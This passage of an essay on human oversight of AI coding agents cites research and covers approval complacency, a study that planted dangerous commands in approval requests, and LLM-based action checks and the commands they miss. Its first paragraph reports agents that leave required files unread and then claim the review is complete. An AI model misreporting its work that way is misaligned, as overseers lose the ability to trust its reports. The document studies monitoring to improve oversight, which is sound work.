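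The agent's own summary is an even weaker basis for a review. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the unread files. A user who reads only the summary would have no reason to look further. Hossain and colleagues therefore build their display from a separate recording of the agent's actions, never from its own account.

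### Complacency or a change of method

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to act, and many stop reviewing them. Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This could mean that people become complacent, or that they stop checking every action and intervene only when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of their time.

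A high approval rate does not show whether people are reviewing requests carefully. If 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Researchers also need to know what people do with the dangerous requests.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous approval requests, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a study about coding. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automatic check that uses a language model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous request early refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

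This is strong evidence of complacency about individual requests, though the exact figures may not apply to ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

Interruption rates suggest that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), while experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. Within Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

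Interruptions may rise for other reasons, however. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, but users who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. A turn without approval requests may contain many more actions, so interruptions per action could fall even as interruptions per turn rise.

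The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons in the published list. People are evidently still steering their agents, but these figures don't show that they are protecting themselves from harm. Both readings may therefore be partly right, since users may pay attention to where the work is going but very little to whether a particular command is safe.

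By default, Claude Code used to ask users before every command and every change to a file, so nobody could start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions with the check.

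On his weblog, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do serious damage, a limit that works even when nobody is paying attention.

### Measuring whether supervision works

Approval and interruption rates don't measure how much harm people prevent. A more direct measure is the number of harmful actions a person catches per hour of attention. At the median times in the study by Hossain and colleagues, a person shown the short description would catch about 50 harmful requests an hour, and a person shown the combined effect would catch about 41. The short description is better by this measure, even though people who used it approved more than half of the harmful requests. Researchers therefore also need to report the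 share of harmful actions that people catch.

The figures look very different when harm is rare. Suppose that one request in 100 is harmful, not half of them, and that people behave as they did in the study:

| For every 100 requests | Short description | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 27 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Chance of catching the harmful one | 45% | 76% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8 | 14 |

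With the better display, the user would have a 76% chance of stopping one harmful action, but would spend almost an hour and refuse 14 harmless requests. That would be worthwhile if the harmful action were a bank transfer, but not if it were a change to a shopping list. Results in practice would probably be worse, because people who almost never see a harmful request have little reason to keep looking for one.

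Researchers should also measure what people add to an automatic check. In Anthropic's experiment, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. If the check and the testers had both reviewed every command, the share of dangerous commands blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People may add more where the right answer depends on what they want, since no check can detect that the traveller would rather pay more than arrive at midnight. The experiment couldn't measure this because the testers had no goals of their own for the agent to misunderstand.

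Researchers could test whether experienced users step in when it matters by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in long sessions on people's own projects. They would randomly assign some experienced users to approve each action and others to let the agent run and interrupt it when necessary, and record how long each person spent looking at the agent's work. If the second group stopped at least as large a share of the planted actions while spending less time looking, the drop in approvals would be a sensible change of method. The researchers would have to count actions stopped before they took effect separately from damage repaired afterwards, because an agent can delete a folder or send an email faster than anyone can press stop.
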